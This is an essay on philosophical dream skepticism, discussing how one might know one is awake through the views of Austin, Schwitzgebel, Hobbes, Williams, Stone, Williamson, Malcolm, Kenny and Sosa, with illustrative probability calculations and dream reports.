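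### Austin and the Pope

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who liked to check philosophical theories against ordinary speech and facts, made a much bolder claim than any of these. He held that every dream differs from waking experience. In *Sense and Sensibilia*, based on his lectures and published in 1962 after his death, he finds it quite obvious that dreaming of being presented to the Pope is not "qualitatively indistinguishable" from really being presented to him.

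One of Austin's arguments is that people describe some waking experiences as having "a dream-like quality", a phrase that would be meaningless if dreams had no quality of their own. Leite, who defends Austin, thinks this argument fails because the phrase could get its meaning from typical dreams, even if a few dreams were exactly like being awake. A few such dreams would be enough to support Austin's opponent, A. J. Ayer, who claimed only that some delusive experiences are indistinguishable from real perception.

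In lectures at Berkeley in 1958, Austin dropped the argument about language and listed specific differences instead:

- Dreams have different boundaries in time and space.
- A dream is like a story that someone tells. If the story doesn't mention the weather, one can't ask what the weather was.
- Things often happen to the dreamer, who does less than in waking life.
- The balance of the senses is different, with few smells, for instance.
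- The balance of the emotions is different too.

The remark about the weather describes gappiness in Schwitzgebel and Moore's sense. When someone really meets the Pope, there is weather outside, whether or not anybody notices it. The few smells concern sensory richness, and the boundaries concern continuity. Austin's "dream-like quality" is therefore a collection of signs, and a particular dream might lack some of them.

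Leite interprets the list as an ordinary generalization from experience. After meeting enough cats, we conclude that cats don't talk. We can conceive of a talking cat, but this gives us no reason to expect one. Similarly, a lifetime of dreaming and hearing about other people's dreams supports the conclusion that no dream is just like being awake. Leite finds it very plausible that the facts favor Austin, but he does not try to establish this.

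One weakness of the comparison with cats is that a talking cat would attract attention, but a dream just like waking life might not. The person could later mistake it for something that really happened, as people with narcolepsy sometimes do. The dreams people remember as dreams may therefore include too few of the convincing ones.

### Can one use what one knows about dreams?

All of these tests require some knowledge of what dreams are like. A person who wonders whether they are dreaming may feel that they can no longer rely on this knowledge, since their belief that dreams have few smells, for example, could itself be part of a dream.

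Leite answers with a principle he finds in Austin, that a doubt needs a specific reason to support it. If I say there is a goldfinch in the garden, someone can fairly ask whether it might be a woodpecker, because woodpeckers have red heads too. I can dismiss the suggestion that it is an alien spying device, because nothing supports it. But if I have reason to distrust a source, because I have learned that he is a habitual liar, I can't use other things he has told me to show that he is trustworthy.

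Leite allows that there may always be some reason to suspect that one is dreaming, since people often have lifelike dreams in which they are convinced that they are awake. But he argues that if dreams are as Austin describes them, this is a reason to suspect that one is in a state with few smells and no backstory, and the person can check for both. It is not a reason to suspect that one is in a state exactly like being awake, because people don't have dreams of that kind. Similarly, a warning about forged banknotes without watermarks is a reason to look for the watermark, but no reason to doubt that the forgeries lack one.

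This reply seems right as long as the description of dreams is right. But some dream researchers believe that dreams are occasionally indistinguishable from waking life. If they have good evidence for this, then one has a reason to suspect that one is in a dream exactly like being awake, and by Leite's own principle one can't just dismiss that suspicion. His defense of Austin therefore depends on dream research as much as the tests do.

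Discussing Leite's 2024 book, *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Wright (2025) makes a more basic objection in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?* (the title refers to G. E. Moore). Leite again maintains in the book that he knows what dreams are like and that his present experience is nothing like them. Wright finds this reply uninteresting. He sees skepticism as a paradox that arises within our ordinary beliefs, because what we believe about how people get knowledge conflicts with what we think we know. We need an explanation of where the skeptical argument goes wrong. Repeating some of those beliefs doesn't provide one, just as insisting that things move doesn't explain where Zeno's arguments against motion go wrong.

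Wright also charges Leite with circularity. Leite maintains that a waking person has plenty of information that rules out dreaming, even though a dreamer would not. Wright replies that to use this information, the person must first know that they are awake. He compares them to someone who reads 10:51 on a town clock, concludes that it is 10:51, and then concludes that the clock must be accurate because it shows the correct time. That person has not checked the clock. Wright holds that one cannot rely on evidence while leaving open whether the conditions it needs to count as evidence are met. For ordinary perceptual knowledge, one such condition is that the person is not dreaming.

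Leite had already answered an earlier version of this charge in the book, arguing that evidence can decisively refute a hypothesis even if nobody who started out neutral could use it to reject the hypothesis. Wright quotes this answer and calls it "simply wrong", at least when the evidence consists of ordinary claims about the world around us. In 2009, Leite had made a stronger claim about dreams, that a person could suspend their confidence that they are awake, compare their experience with what they know about dreams, and conclude that they are awake.

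Wright's objection seems to affect only part of this comparison. He accepts that people can often know their current mental states just by reflecting on them, so noticing a smell or a string of seeming memories need not be circular. But a person learned what dreams are like by waking from them and listening to other people, and has to trust that this really happened. Leite would say that there is no reason to doubt it. Wright, following Wittgenstein, holds that all inquiry rests on some presuppositions that we are entitled to even though nobody has established them. If so, we may reasonably assume that we are awake, but our entitlement doesn't come from the tests.

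### About a thousand to one

Schwitzgebel avoids much of this dispute by asking how confident he should be that he is awake, rather than whether he knows it. He expresses the answer as a credence, a degree of confidence stated as a probability.

Besides rich sensory detail and the pinch, he relies on several signs of continuity. His surroundings are mundane and stable. He remembers walking across campus after lunch, and this fits with his memories of the morning, the day before and the past year. He thinks written words change and scatter in dreams, but the words on the page in front of him don't. He also thinks light switches don't work in dreams, and when he flicks the switches in his office, the lighting changes. Words could stay the same and still be gibberish, so reading the page for its meaning would be a separate test, one of intelligible content, like checking a chess move.

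Combining several signs of being awake removes less doubt if those signs tend to occur together in dreams. Suppose that one dream in ten is as vivid as waking life, one in ten is as continuous, and one in ten is as intelligible. If these qualities occur independently, only one dream in a thousand has all three. But if dreams that are realistic in one respect tend to be realistic in the others, the figure could be close to one in ten.

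Schwitzgebel has specific reasons for doubt. He seems to remember false awakenings, dreams in which he judged he had woken up in an ordinary, stable world. He also knows that several prominent dream researchers reject his favorite theory. He would not bet a thousand dollars to win one dollar that he could never have experiences just like these in his sleep, and he isn't sure he would bet even five.

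He is much more confident that he is awake now, because an experience that could occur in a dream usually doesn't. A credence of 90% seems unreasonably low to him and 99.999% unreasonably high, since he would not stake his retirement savings to win a dollar. He settles on 99.9%, give or take a factor of ten in the remaining doubt. He supports this with a rough calculation, which he completes in a note:

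| What he considers | Factor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| He is wrong about the general features of dreams | 20% | 20% |
| If so, he commonly has mundane, office-like experiences in dreams | 20% | 4% |
| If so, an experience of this kind is a dream | 5% | 0.2% |
| Allowance for doubts about how to assign credences in such cases | 50% | 0.1% |
| Allowance for being "skeptical about skepticism" | 50% | 0.05% |

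The 4% is his credence that he often has dreams like this, not his credence that he is dreaming. That leaves 96% for the view that he doesn't often have them, which he considers rather high for a claim about something so poorly understood. He uses 5% because, even if he often dreams of being in his office, he is probably awake most of the time when he seems to be there. The final figure is one in 2,000, which he treats as roughly 0.1%.

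The last two factors are questionable. If he is unsure how to assign credences, the right figure could be higher or lower, but halving the result allows only for a lower one. Without these two factors his result would be 0.2%, which is still within his margin.

The figures for dreams matter much more. Someone sure that office-like dreams are common would replace both 20% figures with 100% and get a 1.25% chance of dreaming. Someone with only a 2% doubt at each of those steps would get 0.0005%. Schwitzgebel also uses a single 20% doubt for all the general features of dreams, as if they would fail together. Someone with evidence that vividness and continuity fail separately could reasonably be more confident of being awake.

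Philosophers have offered arguments that would justify complete certainty that one is awake. One argument, suggested by Wittgenstein's remarks, is that being awake is a framework assumption that a rational person can't question. Another is that the word "I" can only refer to someone who is awake. Schwitzgebel finds the first attractive, but he isn't certain that any of these arguments is correct, so they can't make him certain that he is awake.

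A doubt of this size can occasionally affect what it is reasonable to do. While revising the paper, Schwitzgebel walked across an empty campus to borrow books about dreams, having just read about false awakenings. By his estimate, his credence that he was dreaming had risen to about 0.3%, and he spread his arms and leapt in case he could fly.

He later calculated whether this made sense. He valued flying in a dream at 100, and gave himself a 50% chance of managing it if he was dreaming. He valued a failed leap at −0.1 if he was awake and −1.05 if he was dreaming, and walking on to a library in a dream at −1. On these figures, leaping had an expected value of about +0.05, and walking on about −0.003.

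With the same values, leaping is worthwhile only if the chance of dreaming is above roughly 0.2%, so his usual 0.1% would not have justified it. He did not take off. He would have expected to fly half the time in a dream and never when awake, so the failed leap should have lowered his credence that he was dreaming from 0.3% to about 0.15%, too low to justify a second attempt.

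## The objection that a dreamer would not notice the gaps

Most of these signs of being awake are things that dreams lack, such as a backstory or print that stays still. But a dreamer who looked for one of them might be satisfied with whatever turned up. Someone who can believe that he is his own father can presumably also believe that he remembers buying the tea, or that the knight guards f6. The dreamer would then fail to notice the dream's irrationality because of the same credulity that produces it.

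Thomas Hobbes raised this objection to Descartes's coherence test in 1641, and the exchange appears in *Objections to Descartes’s Meditations, and his Replies* (2006). Hobbes asks whether someone who isn't sure if he is dreaming could also dream that his dream fits in with a long series of past events. If so, he would accept those events as real, just as he might if he were awake.

Descartes replied that a dreamer cannot really connect his dream with his past, though he may dream that he does, and that he will easily recognize the mistake when he wakes up. *Lucid Dreams and Dream Skepticism* (Petkovic, 2014) discusses Robert Hanna's reading of the first part of this reply, on which only waking experiences are actually coherent, though some dreams appear to be. This may well be true, but a person whose experience seems to fit their past must still decide whether it really does.

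The second part of the reply comes too late to help the dreamer, and people don't always recognize the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, published an essay on reasoning in his own dreams. One reader responded that he had dreamed of looking up an unusual word in the *New York Times* archive, finding an article that defined it, and adding the article to a dictionary's discussion page. He realized a few hours later that he had been asleep. He then did it all again while awake, and found an article that defined the word.

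Hobbes also asked whether an atheist could use the test, since Descartes held that all certainty depends on knowing God. Descartes answered that an atheist can infer from his memories that he is awake, but can't be certain that this is a good enough sign.

### Dreams of being awake

Hobbes's objection requires only that such a dream be possible, but people report actually having them. False awakenings are an especially serious problem for anyone who is confident they are awake because they remember getting up.

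Another of Yudkowsky's readers has such dreams a few times a month. He seems to wake up, sees his alarm clock and his spouse, and finds that he can't move. In one dream, a burglar was going through his closet. He decided it was very unlikely that a burglar had silently defeated his deadbolt and that he himself had spontaneously become paralyzed, so he waited for the scene to end. A third reader reasoned similarly when he was half awake and heard breaking glass. He expected to hear a car door or an engine next if the sound was real, heard neither, and went back to sleep. In the morning, he found his car window broken and his CDs gone.

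Yudkowsky dreamed that a journal had published one of his articles in German without permission. Half awake, he realized that the dream was no evidence of this and that he needed to get up and search for the issue online. He fell asleep again and dreamed that he had searched and found it. This happened several times, and each time he half woke, noticed he was still in bed, and concluded that he had not yet looked. He had a good test but kept dreaming that he had carried it out, which is the possibility that worried Wright.

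People can also fall asleep without noticing. In the chapter *Of Imagination* in *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes says dreams are hardest to recognize when someone nods off in a chair, fully dressed and with a troubled mind. His example is Marcus Brutus, who saw an apparition in his tent the night before a battle. Historians commonly called it a vision, but Hobbes thinks it was a short dream. Brutus didn't know he had slept, so he had no reason to think it was a dream, even afterward.

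In *Dreams vs. Argumentum ad Lapidem* (2016), the essayist Brian Tomasik records several dreams in which he considered whether he was dreaming or took it for granted that he wasn't. The title refers to Samuel Johnson's attempt to refute Berkeley by kicking a stone. In a dream from 2013, a friend remarks in the car that people who harvest hay don't like their jobs. Ten minutes later, they arrive at a house with a carved wooden sign saying that people who harvest hay do like their jobs. Tomasik is amazed and wonders whether he is dreaming. He decides that he can't be, because dreams are fuzzier than this and the wood of the porch feels totally solid. He then tells himself that it could still be a very lifelike dream, and grudgingly agrees that he should at least raise his probability that he is dreaming. He still doubts it, and later wakes up.

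Tomasik's belief that dreams are fuzzy may even be correct as a generalization. He applied it to the porch and got the wrong answer.

In a dream from June 2016, he jokes to an old friend that he sometimes dreams of meeting old friends. He means it sarcastically, because he is sure that this meeting is real. In a 2018 dream, he sees a cat turn into a small toy. He asks himself how this can happen when he is obviously not dreaming, and suggests that the toy was there all along and the cat is hiding.

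Tomasik did better in December 2016, when he suspected that he was dreaming and thought of testing this with a calculation too difficult to do in his sleep. He then realized that he might only dream that he had got the right answer, a problem that also affects Kelvin's test in *Solaris*. Tomasik spent another minute or two looking for a better test, until his mother smiled and he saw that her teeth were orange. He concluded that he was dreaming and managed to wake himself up. It is hard to see why orange teeth convinced him when the sign about hay had not.

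Tomasik selected these dreams because they were relevant, and he could report only dreams he remembered after waking. They are evidence that a dreamer can look for signs of being awake and seem to find them, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

### An illustrative calculation

How often dreams contain stable detail matters a good deal. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person who hasn't yet checked anything gives themselves a 1 in 12 chance of dreaming, as if dreams took up two of every 24 hours. The odds of dreaming are then 1 to 11. Suppose also that a waking person who looks for stable detail always finds it, and that dreams contain it 1 time in 1,000. Finding stable detail multiplies the odds of dreaming by 1/1,000, which lowers them to 1 to 11,000, a chance of about 1 in 11,000.

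This assumes that dreamers find detail only when it is there. Suppose instead that half the time, dreamers who look for detail seem to find it even when it isn't there. Seeming to find it then only halves the odds of dreaming, to 1 to 22, which is a chance of 1 in 23.

More generally, if a dreamer who looks seems to find stable detail with probability *s*, the chance of dreaming after seeming to find it is *s*/(*s* + 11):

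| How often a dreamer who looks seems to find stable detail | Chance of dreaming after seeming to find it |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 111 |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 in 23 |
| Always | 1 in 12 |

How often dreams really contain stable detail has almost no effect on the last two rows. Even if dreams never contained any, but dreamers seemed to find it half the time, someone who passed the test would still have a 1 in 23 chance of being in a dream. However credulous dreamers are, that chance never rises above the original 1 in 12, so at worst the test is worthless, and passing it is never evidence of dreaming.

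Schwitzgebel reached a doubt of about 0.1% in a different way, relying partly on the detail he experienced in several senses at once. To lower his doubt from 1 in 12 to 0.1% with this test alone, he would have to think that a dreamer who looked for such detail would seem to find it only about once in 90 times.

The calculation also leaves out how often people run the test. If they run it a tenth as often in an hour of dreaming as in an hour of waking life, running it is already evidence of being awake, and the chance of dreaming falls from 1 in 23 to 1 in 221. For some people, though, running the test might be evidence of dreaming. Lawrence Crocker (2019) writes that he asks himself whether he is awake only in dreams, when something seems faintly suspicious, such as a bear in the woods that turns out to be a high school friend in a football uniform reading Plato. He almost always concludes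 that he is awake, and he is always wrong. If that were strictly true, asking the question would be strong evidence that he was dreaming, but he was presumably awake when he wrote about it.

### The asymmetry reply

Hobbes thought he could tell that he was awake despite his own objection. In *Leviathan*, he observes that in dreams he doesn't often or constantly think of the same people and places as when awake, or remember such long trains of coherent thoughts. When awake, he also often notices the absurdity of dreams, but he never dreams of the absurdity of his waking thoughts. This satisfies him that he knows he is awake when he is, "though when I dream I think myself awake".

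The asymmetry reply is that a dreamer's inability to tell that they are dreaming does not show that a waking person cannot tell that they are awake. Bernard Williams developed it in the twentieth century. According to Petkovic, Williams thought that dream skepticism depends on confusing the ability to tell that one is awake when one is awake with the ability to tell that one is dreaming when one is dreaming. A person can have one ability without the other, just as the living can tell that they are alive even though the dead can't tell that they are dead.

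Death is an extreme example, because the dead can't do anything. Williams's better example is anoxia, a lack of oxygen that sometimes affected pilots at high altitude. It turned their fingernails blue but also made them overconfident, so they ignored this sign. In an idealized version, no anoxic pilot can tell that he is anoxic. Williams thinks it would be absurd to conclude that a pilot with plenty of oxygen can't tell that he isn't anoxic.

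Williams thinks Descartes misunderstood what dreaming is like by imagining a dreamer who reasons well but has misleading experiences. If dreams were like that, Williams agrees, it would be unclear how anyone could tell whether they were dreaming, because a rational inquirer would be in the same position whether dreaming or awake. But he thinks dreaming can distort every consideration a person might use, so the dreamer can't rationally settle the question. The poor judgment that the skeptic used to explain why the dreamer passes the tests is, for Williams, the reason the dreamer's verdict should not count against ours.

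The comparison with anoxia depends on the kind of mistake the pilot makes. Williams's pilot has blue fingernails and ignores them. If anoxia made blue fingernails look pink, a healthy pilot who saw pink fingernails would have much less reason for confidence. Dreamers might make either mistake. Tomasik overlooked the significance of the hay sign, and he also felt a solid porch that wasn't there.

Jim Stone (1984), in *Dreaming and Certainty*, identifies the fallacy more exactly. The skeptic argues that because I can believe I am wide awake when I am asleep, I can't know I am wide awake when I am. But the premise shows only that people can hold this belief mistakenly. It doesn't follow that everyone who holds it has inconclusive evidence, since different people can hold the same belief for different reasons. One mathematician may believe a theorem because she has a valid proof, and her proof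 is no less conclusive if another mathematician believes the theorem because of a proof with an error he hasn't noticed.

A skeptic will ask how a person knows that she is the one with the valid proof. Stone answers the parallel question about being awake by calling the state "self-recognizing". A wide-awake person is lucid, alert, attentive and clear-headed, and these qualities enable her to recognize that she has them, as long as nothing appears to count against it. People who lack these qualities can wrongly believe that they are wide awake because they may be unable to detect their mistake. Stone allows that a person who is awake might doubt it if he suddenly met a man he believed long dead.

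Many good states are not self-recognizing. Stone remarks that beginning philosophy students sometimes show considerable intelligence without realizing it, because they can't yet tell intelligent comments from foolish ones. Accurate perception isn't self-recognizing either, because we can't tell from an experience itself what caused it.

Stone thinks this would beg the question against the skeptic only if a person first had to know that they were not asleep, and then use this to establish that their evidence was conclusive. If being wide awake is self-recognizing, they learn both at once. He admits that they can't prove to the skeptic that they are right, but he doesn't see why this should bother them.

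Stone's account covers only people who are wide awake, with their faculties working as well as they can. A driver late at night may be alert enough to steer but not to judge how tired she is. Stone also concedes that a wide-awake person can hallucinate without knowing it, so if dreams are hallucinations, knowing that one is wide awake doesn't help one learn about the world. He therefore needs a form of the imagination model, on which dreams are fantasies like daydreams and contain only the detail we give them. An imagined man in a suit, for example, may have no particular number of stripes on his tie. Stone thinks that if this model is correct, "Descartes need only pinch himself", because a wide-awake person can immediately distinguish real sense experience from dreaming.

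### What counts as evidence

Timothy Williamson offers a reason why the waking person may be better off even if the dreamer can't tell the difference. *Knowledge First* (Williamson 2014) compares a good case, in which someone knows that she has hands, with a bad case, in which she is a brain in a vat and everything appears the same to her. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what they know. Her evidence therefore includes the fact that she has hands only in the good case, whereas many philosophers assume that her evidence is the same in both. In the bad case, she can't tell that she lacks this evidence, and that is part of what is wrong with her situation.

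The same reasoning applies to dreams. If I am awake and reading a printed page, then on Williamson's view my evidence can include the fact that there is a page with stable print in front of me. A dreamer's evidence can't include this if there is no page, however things seem. On his view, the dreamer has an excuse for believing there is a page, but not a justification.

The disagreement about evidence explains why the illustrative calculation gives such different answers. The result is 1 in 11,000 for someone entitled to use "there is stable detail here" as evidence, but 1 in 23 for someone entitled only to "I seem to find stable detail here". A skeptic will insist on the second description, because it is the only one a person can be sure of both when awake and when dreaming. Williamson replies that we have no right to expect that we can always tell what evidence we have. He doubts that even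 appearances are always easy to know, and says he finds it confusing to introspect on how things appear to him.

This is a reasonable defense of using the stronger evidence when one has it, but a person who wonders whether they are dreaming is also wondering whether they have that evidence.

### Does the reply show that anyone can tell?

The asymmetry reply defeats one skeptical argument. Even if dreamers can't tell that they are dreaming, it doesn't follow that waking people can't tell that they are awake. But that conclusion could still be true, so the reply doesn't show that waking people can tell. The pilot with enough oxygen can tell that he has enough because his judgment is sound and his fingernails indicate his condition. A waking person likewise needs sound judgment and a sign that indicates being awake. Hobbes, Williams and Stone each describe such signs, but the asymmetry alone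 doesn't provide them.

Petkovic argues that Hobbes's objection also threatens Williams's version. If I am really considering whether I am awake, perhaps I can tell that I am. But I might only be dreaming that I am considering it. Jonathan Ichikawa has a related complaint about the comparison with death, which Petkovic reports. Nobody can sensibly ask whether their present experience is a case of being dead, because the dead have no experiences, but people can sensibly ask whether it is a dream. (Ichikawa was criticizing Ernest Sosa, who combines an asymmetry reply with an argument that judging shows one is awake.)

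Petkovic thinks these replies succeed only for externalists, who hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer can't check by reflection. If the real coherence of my experience is enough to justify my belief that I'm awake, it doesn't matter that a dreamer would have the illusion of coherence. Petkovic assumes that I must also be able to rule out the illusion.

That is a demanding requirement. Drunk people often feel sober, and a drunk person might misremember having had only water. If I had to rule out every state in which I would wrongly judge myself sober, using only that judgment, I could never know that I was sober, and few people would accept that conclusion. But the comparison only partly supports the asymmetry reply, because a driver who feels sober can take a breath test and have another person read the result, while a dreamer could dream both the test and the other person.

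Petkovic's own solution is to learn to have lucid dreams. A lucid dreamer can try something impossible in waking life, such as levitating, and will know it is a dream if the attempt succeeds. Schwitzgebel's leap on the campus was a test of this kind, but his failure to fly was only weak evidence that he was awake. Petkovic suggests that one could also try something that is possible only when awake. Hobbes's objection applies here too, because a dreamer might seem to succeed.

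Another difficulty for Williams is that dreamers' judgment may be only partly impaired. Yudkowsky once dreamed about a newspaper article on a different Eliezer Yudkowsky, realized that he was dreaming, and worried that the article might nevertheless exist. Still asleep, he reasoned that he was equally likely to have this dream whether or not the article existed, so by Bayes's theorem the dream was no evidence either way. This reasoning was correct, but he failed to notice that such an article was too improbable to be worth considering. A dreamer like this is more like Descartes's dreamer, who reasons competently from bad premises, than like a pilot who can't judge anything.

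He has also used the asymmetry reply against "modest epistemology", roughly the view that people should consider themselves no more reliable than the average person who thinks equally well of their own reasoning. He argues that this rule would absurdly require everyone who believes they are awake to assign a probability of about one third to being asleep, since sleepers often believe they are awake too. A person can use evidence to learn that they are not a rock, even though a rock can't use evidence to learn that it is one. Similarly, waking people can use evidence that would be of no use to a dreamer. He had once summed this up by saying that dreamers don't know they are dreaming, but "when you are awake, you know you are awake", to which a reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the reader had made the same argument in a dream.

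Another reader there assumed that anyone confident of being awake must have run a test, such as trying to levitate or checking whether written words change. A third disagreed, saying that his dreams don't contain completely detailed scenes or five minutes of eating a salad, so ordinary waking experience is constant evidence that he is awake, even if he wouldn't notice its absence in a dream. The second reader replied that his dreams do contain mundane tasks, and that while dreaming he had explicitly taken vivid experiences as evidence that he was awake.

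The third reader took this to mean that the second had more realistic dreams. The second said this wasn't quite right, because his dreams varied widely in how mundane they were. He had learned to recognize dreams by practicing tests, not by asking whether an experience was too vivid. The third reader answered that recognizing dreams while asleep and recognizing waking life while awake may be separate skills. He thinks that when people who want lucid dreams test during the day whether they are awake, they usually aren't in any doubt and are training a habit they hope to use at night.

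But the skills are not completely independent. Suppose that after this training, a dreamer wrongly seems to find stable detail one time in ten instead of half the time. In the illustrative calculation, a waking person who seems to find it can then lower their estimate of the chance that they are dreaming from 1 in 23 to 1 in 111, although their waking experience has not changed. How well they would have done in a dream therefore matters if their only evidence is how things seem.

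## The view that judging and reasoning show one is awake

Several philosophers think that someone who checks whether the print on a page stays still could learn more about whether they are awake from the fact that they are checking than from the print. If people can't judge, reason or reflect while they dream, then anyone who does these things is awake, however vivid and coherent dreams may be. A mathematician who follows a proof would know she is awake because she is following it, whatever the page looks like.

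This view is an appealing answer to the worry about credulous dreamers. Williams thought that dreamers judge too badly for their verdicts to count against ours, but if dreamers don't judge at all, they have no verdicts to consider.

### Malcolm on sound sleep

Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's, defended the strongest version of this view in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it logically impossible to be both conscious and sound asleep, so someone who dreams in sound sleep has no experiences and makes no judgments. He held that when people say they were afraid or made a decision in a dream, this does not imply that they were afraid or made a decision while asleep, just as dreaming of climbing a mountain does not imply that they climbed one.

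Bernhard (2005), in *Luzide Träume und analytische Philosophie*, illustrates the point with someone who applies for work as a sailor and claims to have experience because they have often dreamed of going to sea. The claim is absurd, but the example proves less than Malcolm needs, because fear, unlike sailing, doesn't require a ship. A person who has nightmares can sensibly say they know what terror feels like.

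Bernhard compares the ordinary view with Malcolm's in four cases:

| Situation | Ordinary view | Malcolm's view |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, "I am awake" | True | Trivially true |
| Awake, "I am dreaming" | False | Nonsense, like "I am dead" |
| Asleep, "I am awake" | False | The sleeper claims nothing |
| Asleep, "I am dreaming" | True, though the sleeper doesn't realize it | The sleeper claims nothing |

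On Malcolm's view, the question "Am I awake or dreaming?" offers no real choice, because a person can assert only one of the answers. He adds that someone who says "I'm awake" is showing that they are awake, not describing their condition, and that they could show it in countless other ways.

The second row of the table is hard to accept. Bernhard mentions a story, told by Ayer, about a barber named Hassan in Baghdad. One night the caliph summoned him to the palace, and Hassan was so overwhelmed by its splendor that he exclaimed, "I am dreaming." He believed this until he died years later. Hassan seems to have been wrong, but Malcolm would have to say that he was talking nonsense.

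Malcolm applies his view to reasoning too, writing that "dreaming that one draws a conclusion is not concluding". If he is right, a mathematician who dreams of a faulty proof has not reasoned in her sleep, so her dream gives her no evidence that her reasoning ever fails.

Most of Malcolm's critics rejected his assumptions about evidence and meaning. He held that what people say after waking is the only criterion of whether they dreamed, and that researchers who used eye movements to tell when people dream were changing the concept of dreaming. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied that a claim doesn't need a strict criterion if it belongs to a theory that explains the evidence simply and well. Thomas Nagel objected that even if Malcolm is right about the word "experience", it doesn't follow that nothing goes on in our minds when we dream. Nagel's objection seems decisive against Malcolm's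 answer to the skeptic. Whatever goes on in the mind of someone dreaming of a fire, the skeptic can ask whether it is going on now, and doesn't need to call it an experience.

One can also deny on factual grounds that dreams are experiences. Daniel Dennett suggested in the 1970s that a dream might enter memory all at once on waking, as if someone had inserted a cassette. A century earlier, Alfred Maury had dreamed a long story about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine, and woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. If the dream had unfolded in order, it is hard to see how it could have built toward a blow that had not yet happened.

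Lucid dreamers, who can signal with their eyes during sleep, are a problem for Malcolm and Dennett. In *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?*, Ichikawa is persuaded by Jennifer Windt's argument that explaining the signals without dream experiences would require adding complicated mechanisms for which there is little evidence. Bernhard concedes that an eye movement could in principle be like talking in one's sleep, so researchers also need the dreamer to confirm the signal after waking. But he thinks the phenomenon is real and that Malcolm's analysis has to change, because it described how people used words like "dream" and "assert" before anyone had established such facts.

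Dennett also replied that people might only dream that they are lucid. Bernhard answers that we might then equally be dreaming whenever we think we know something, which would lead to radical skepticism. This is true, but a skeptic would be happy to accept that conclusion.

### Kenny on judging that one is awake

Anthony Kenny's argument needs only one part of Malcolm's view, that people don't make judgments while dreaming. They may still have experiences. *The Blumenfelds on the Dreaming Argument* (2025), a set of lecture notes, reconstructs the argument like this:

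1. If I judge that I am awake, then I am awake.
2. So a judgment that I am awake cannot be mistaken.
3. So making this judgment gives me knowledge that I am awake, whatever my experience is like.
4. I can judge that I am awake.
5. So I can know that I am awake, whatever my experience is like.

In reply, David and Jean Beer Blumenfeld doubted that sleepers are unable to make judgments. They also argued that even if sleepers can't judge, they can seem to, so seeming to judge that I'm awake doesn't establish that I am really judging.

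The second reply works well if Kenny first notices that he is judging and then infers that he is awake. According to the lecture notes, he probably didn't mean this, because he wanted to know that he was awake without using any criterion. On the reconstruction above, he only needs to make a judgment, not observe himself making it.

But the third step is still doubtful, because a judgment that can't be mistaken isn't always knowledge. *Dreams and Skeptics* (Sosa 2005) gives an example. Someone believes every equation that adds two two-digit numbers to get a third, simply because it has that form, so he believes that 22 + 22 = 44. This belief can't be mistaken, since it is a truth of arithmetic, but it isn't knowledge.

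Kenny could reply that the man's habit would also lead him to believe that 22 + 22 = 45, whereas the habit of judging oneself awake never leads to a false judgment. That is a real difference if the first step is true. But an infallible habit may not give knowledge to someone who can't tell whether they are exercising it.

### Sosa's three options

Ernest Sosa thinks dreams are a more serious threat to knowledge than evil demons. He holds that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning roughly that the person would hold it only if it were true. The possibility of a demon is too remote to make ordinary beliefs unsafe. But people dream every night, so a person could easily have the experience of seeing a fire when there is none.

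Sosa answers with the imagination model, on which dreaming is a kind of imagining. If a lion chases me in my dream, it doesn't follow that a lion chases me while I dream. He thinks the same is true of what I believe, intend and even experience in the dream.

One of Sosa's arguments is moral. A man dreams that he willingly gives in to a neighbor's wife. If he had really consented in his sleep, Sosa thinks, he would deserve some blame even though he did nothing, just as a man deserves blame for a bad intention that sudden paralysis prevents him from carrying out. But it is hardly plausible that the dreamer deserves blame. Sosa concludes that the consent wasn't real, and compares the dreamer to someone who tells a child a story in which he behaves badly.

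Sosa extends this to sensory experience. If I really had an experience just like being chased by a lion, but didn't believe there was a lion or intend to escape, I would seem irrational. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the experience is real but the belief isn't.

The moral argument is not conclusive, because a person whose drink was spiked may really decide to do something bad but deserve no blame for it. Soteriou makes a similar point about drugged people in *Dreams, agency, and judgement* (2017). Gregory notes that McGinn thinks dreamers form real beliefs even though dream experiences are images. If McGinn is right, Sosa's reply to the skeptic fails.

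Soteriou quotes the reply from another of Sosa's papers from 2005. Faced with the proposition that I am awake, I have three options:

- I can believe it. Dreamers only imagine believing things, so if I really believe it, I am awake and my belief is true.
- I can disbelieve it. If I really disbelieve it, I am awake for the same reason, and I am wrong.
- I can suspend judgment. I then avoid a false belief, but I miss a correct answer that I could have had.

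Sosa argues that if I am dreaming, I am not really believing, disbelieving or suspending judgment about whether I am awake. So I can know before I choose that only believing I am awake guarantees that I will be right. The same reasoning supports "I think" and "I exist", since nobody can falsely believe either. Sosa concludes that "I think, therefore I am awake" is as secure as Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

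This argument doesn't require dreams to be gappy or incoherent, and would work even if a dream contained a perfect game of chess. Its conclusion is also stronger than Schwitzgebel's estimate that he is 99.9% likely to be awake, because on this argument the belief that one is awake can't be false.

### How safe is the cogito?

A comparison with Descartes's cogito is reassuring only if the cogito itself is safe from dreams. In *Dreams and Skeptics*, Sosa argues that his model of dreaming puts this in doubt. If I might be dreaming, I might only be imagining that I think I see a fire. The skeptic then threatens my knowledge of my own mind as well as of the fire.

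Sosa separates two senses of "think". In the weaker sense, a person thinks something just by having the thought, as a storyteller has the thought that an old woman lived in a shoe. In the stronger sense, they think it only if they affirm it.

In the weaker sense, "I am thinking" is true even in a dream, because a dreamer still has thoughts. But having a thought isn't knowledge, just as the storyteller can think of a woman without knowing that she existed. In the stronger sense, "I am thinking" can be knowledge, but a dreamer might only dream of affirming it. So neither sense makes "I am thinking" both knowledge and proof against dreams.

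A defender of Descartes can answer that anyone who really affirms that they are affirming something must be right. Sosa grants this but points out that anyone who really sees that there is a fire must also be right. A person can seem to affirm something without affirming it, just as they can seem to see a fire without seeing one. Sosa asks what advantage the cogito has over ordinary perception, and leaves the question for later work.

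His conclusion that being awake is as certain as the cogito could therefore mean either that "I am awake" has the certainty Descartes claimed for his own existence, or that both are about as certain as the fire. The second result would still be worth having, especially for someone who thinks we know about the fire.

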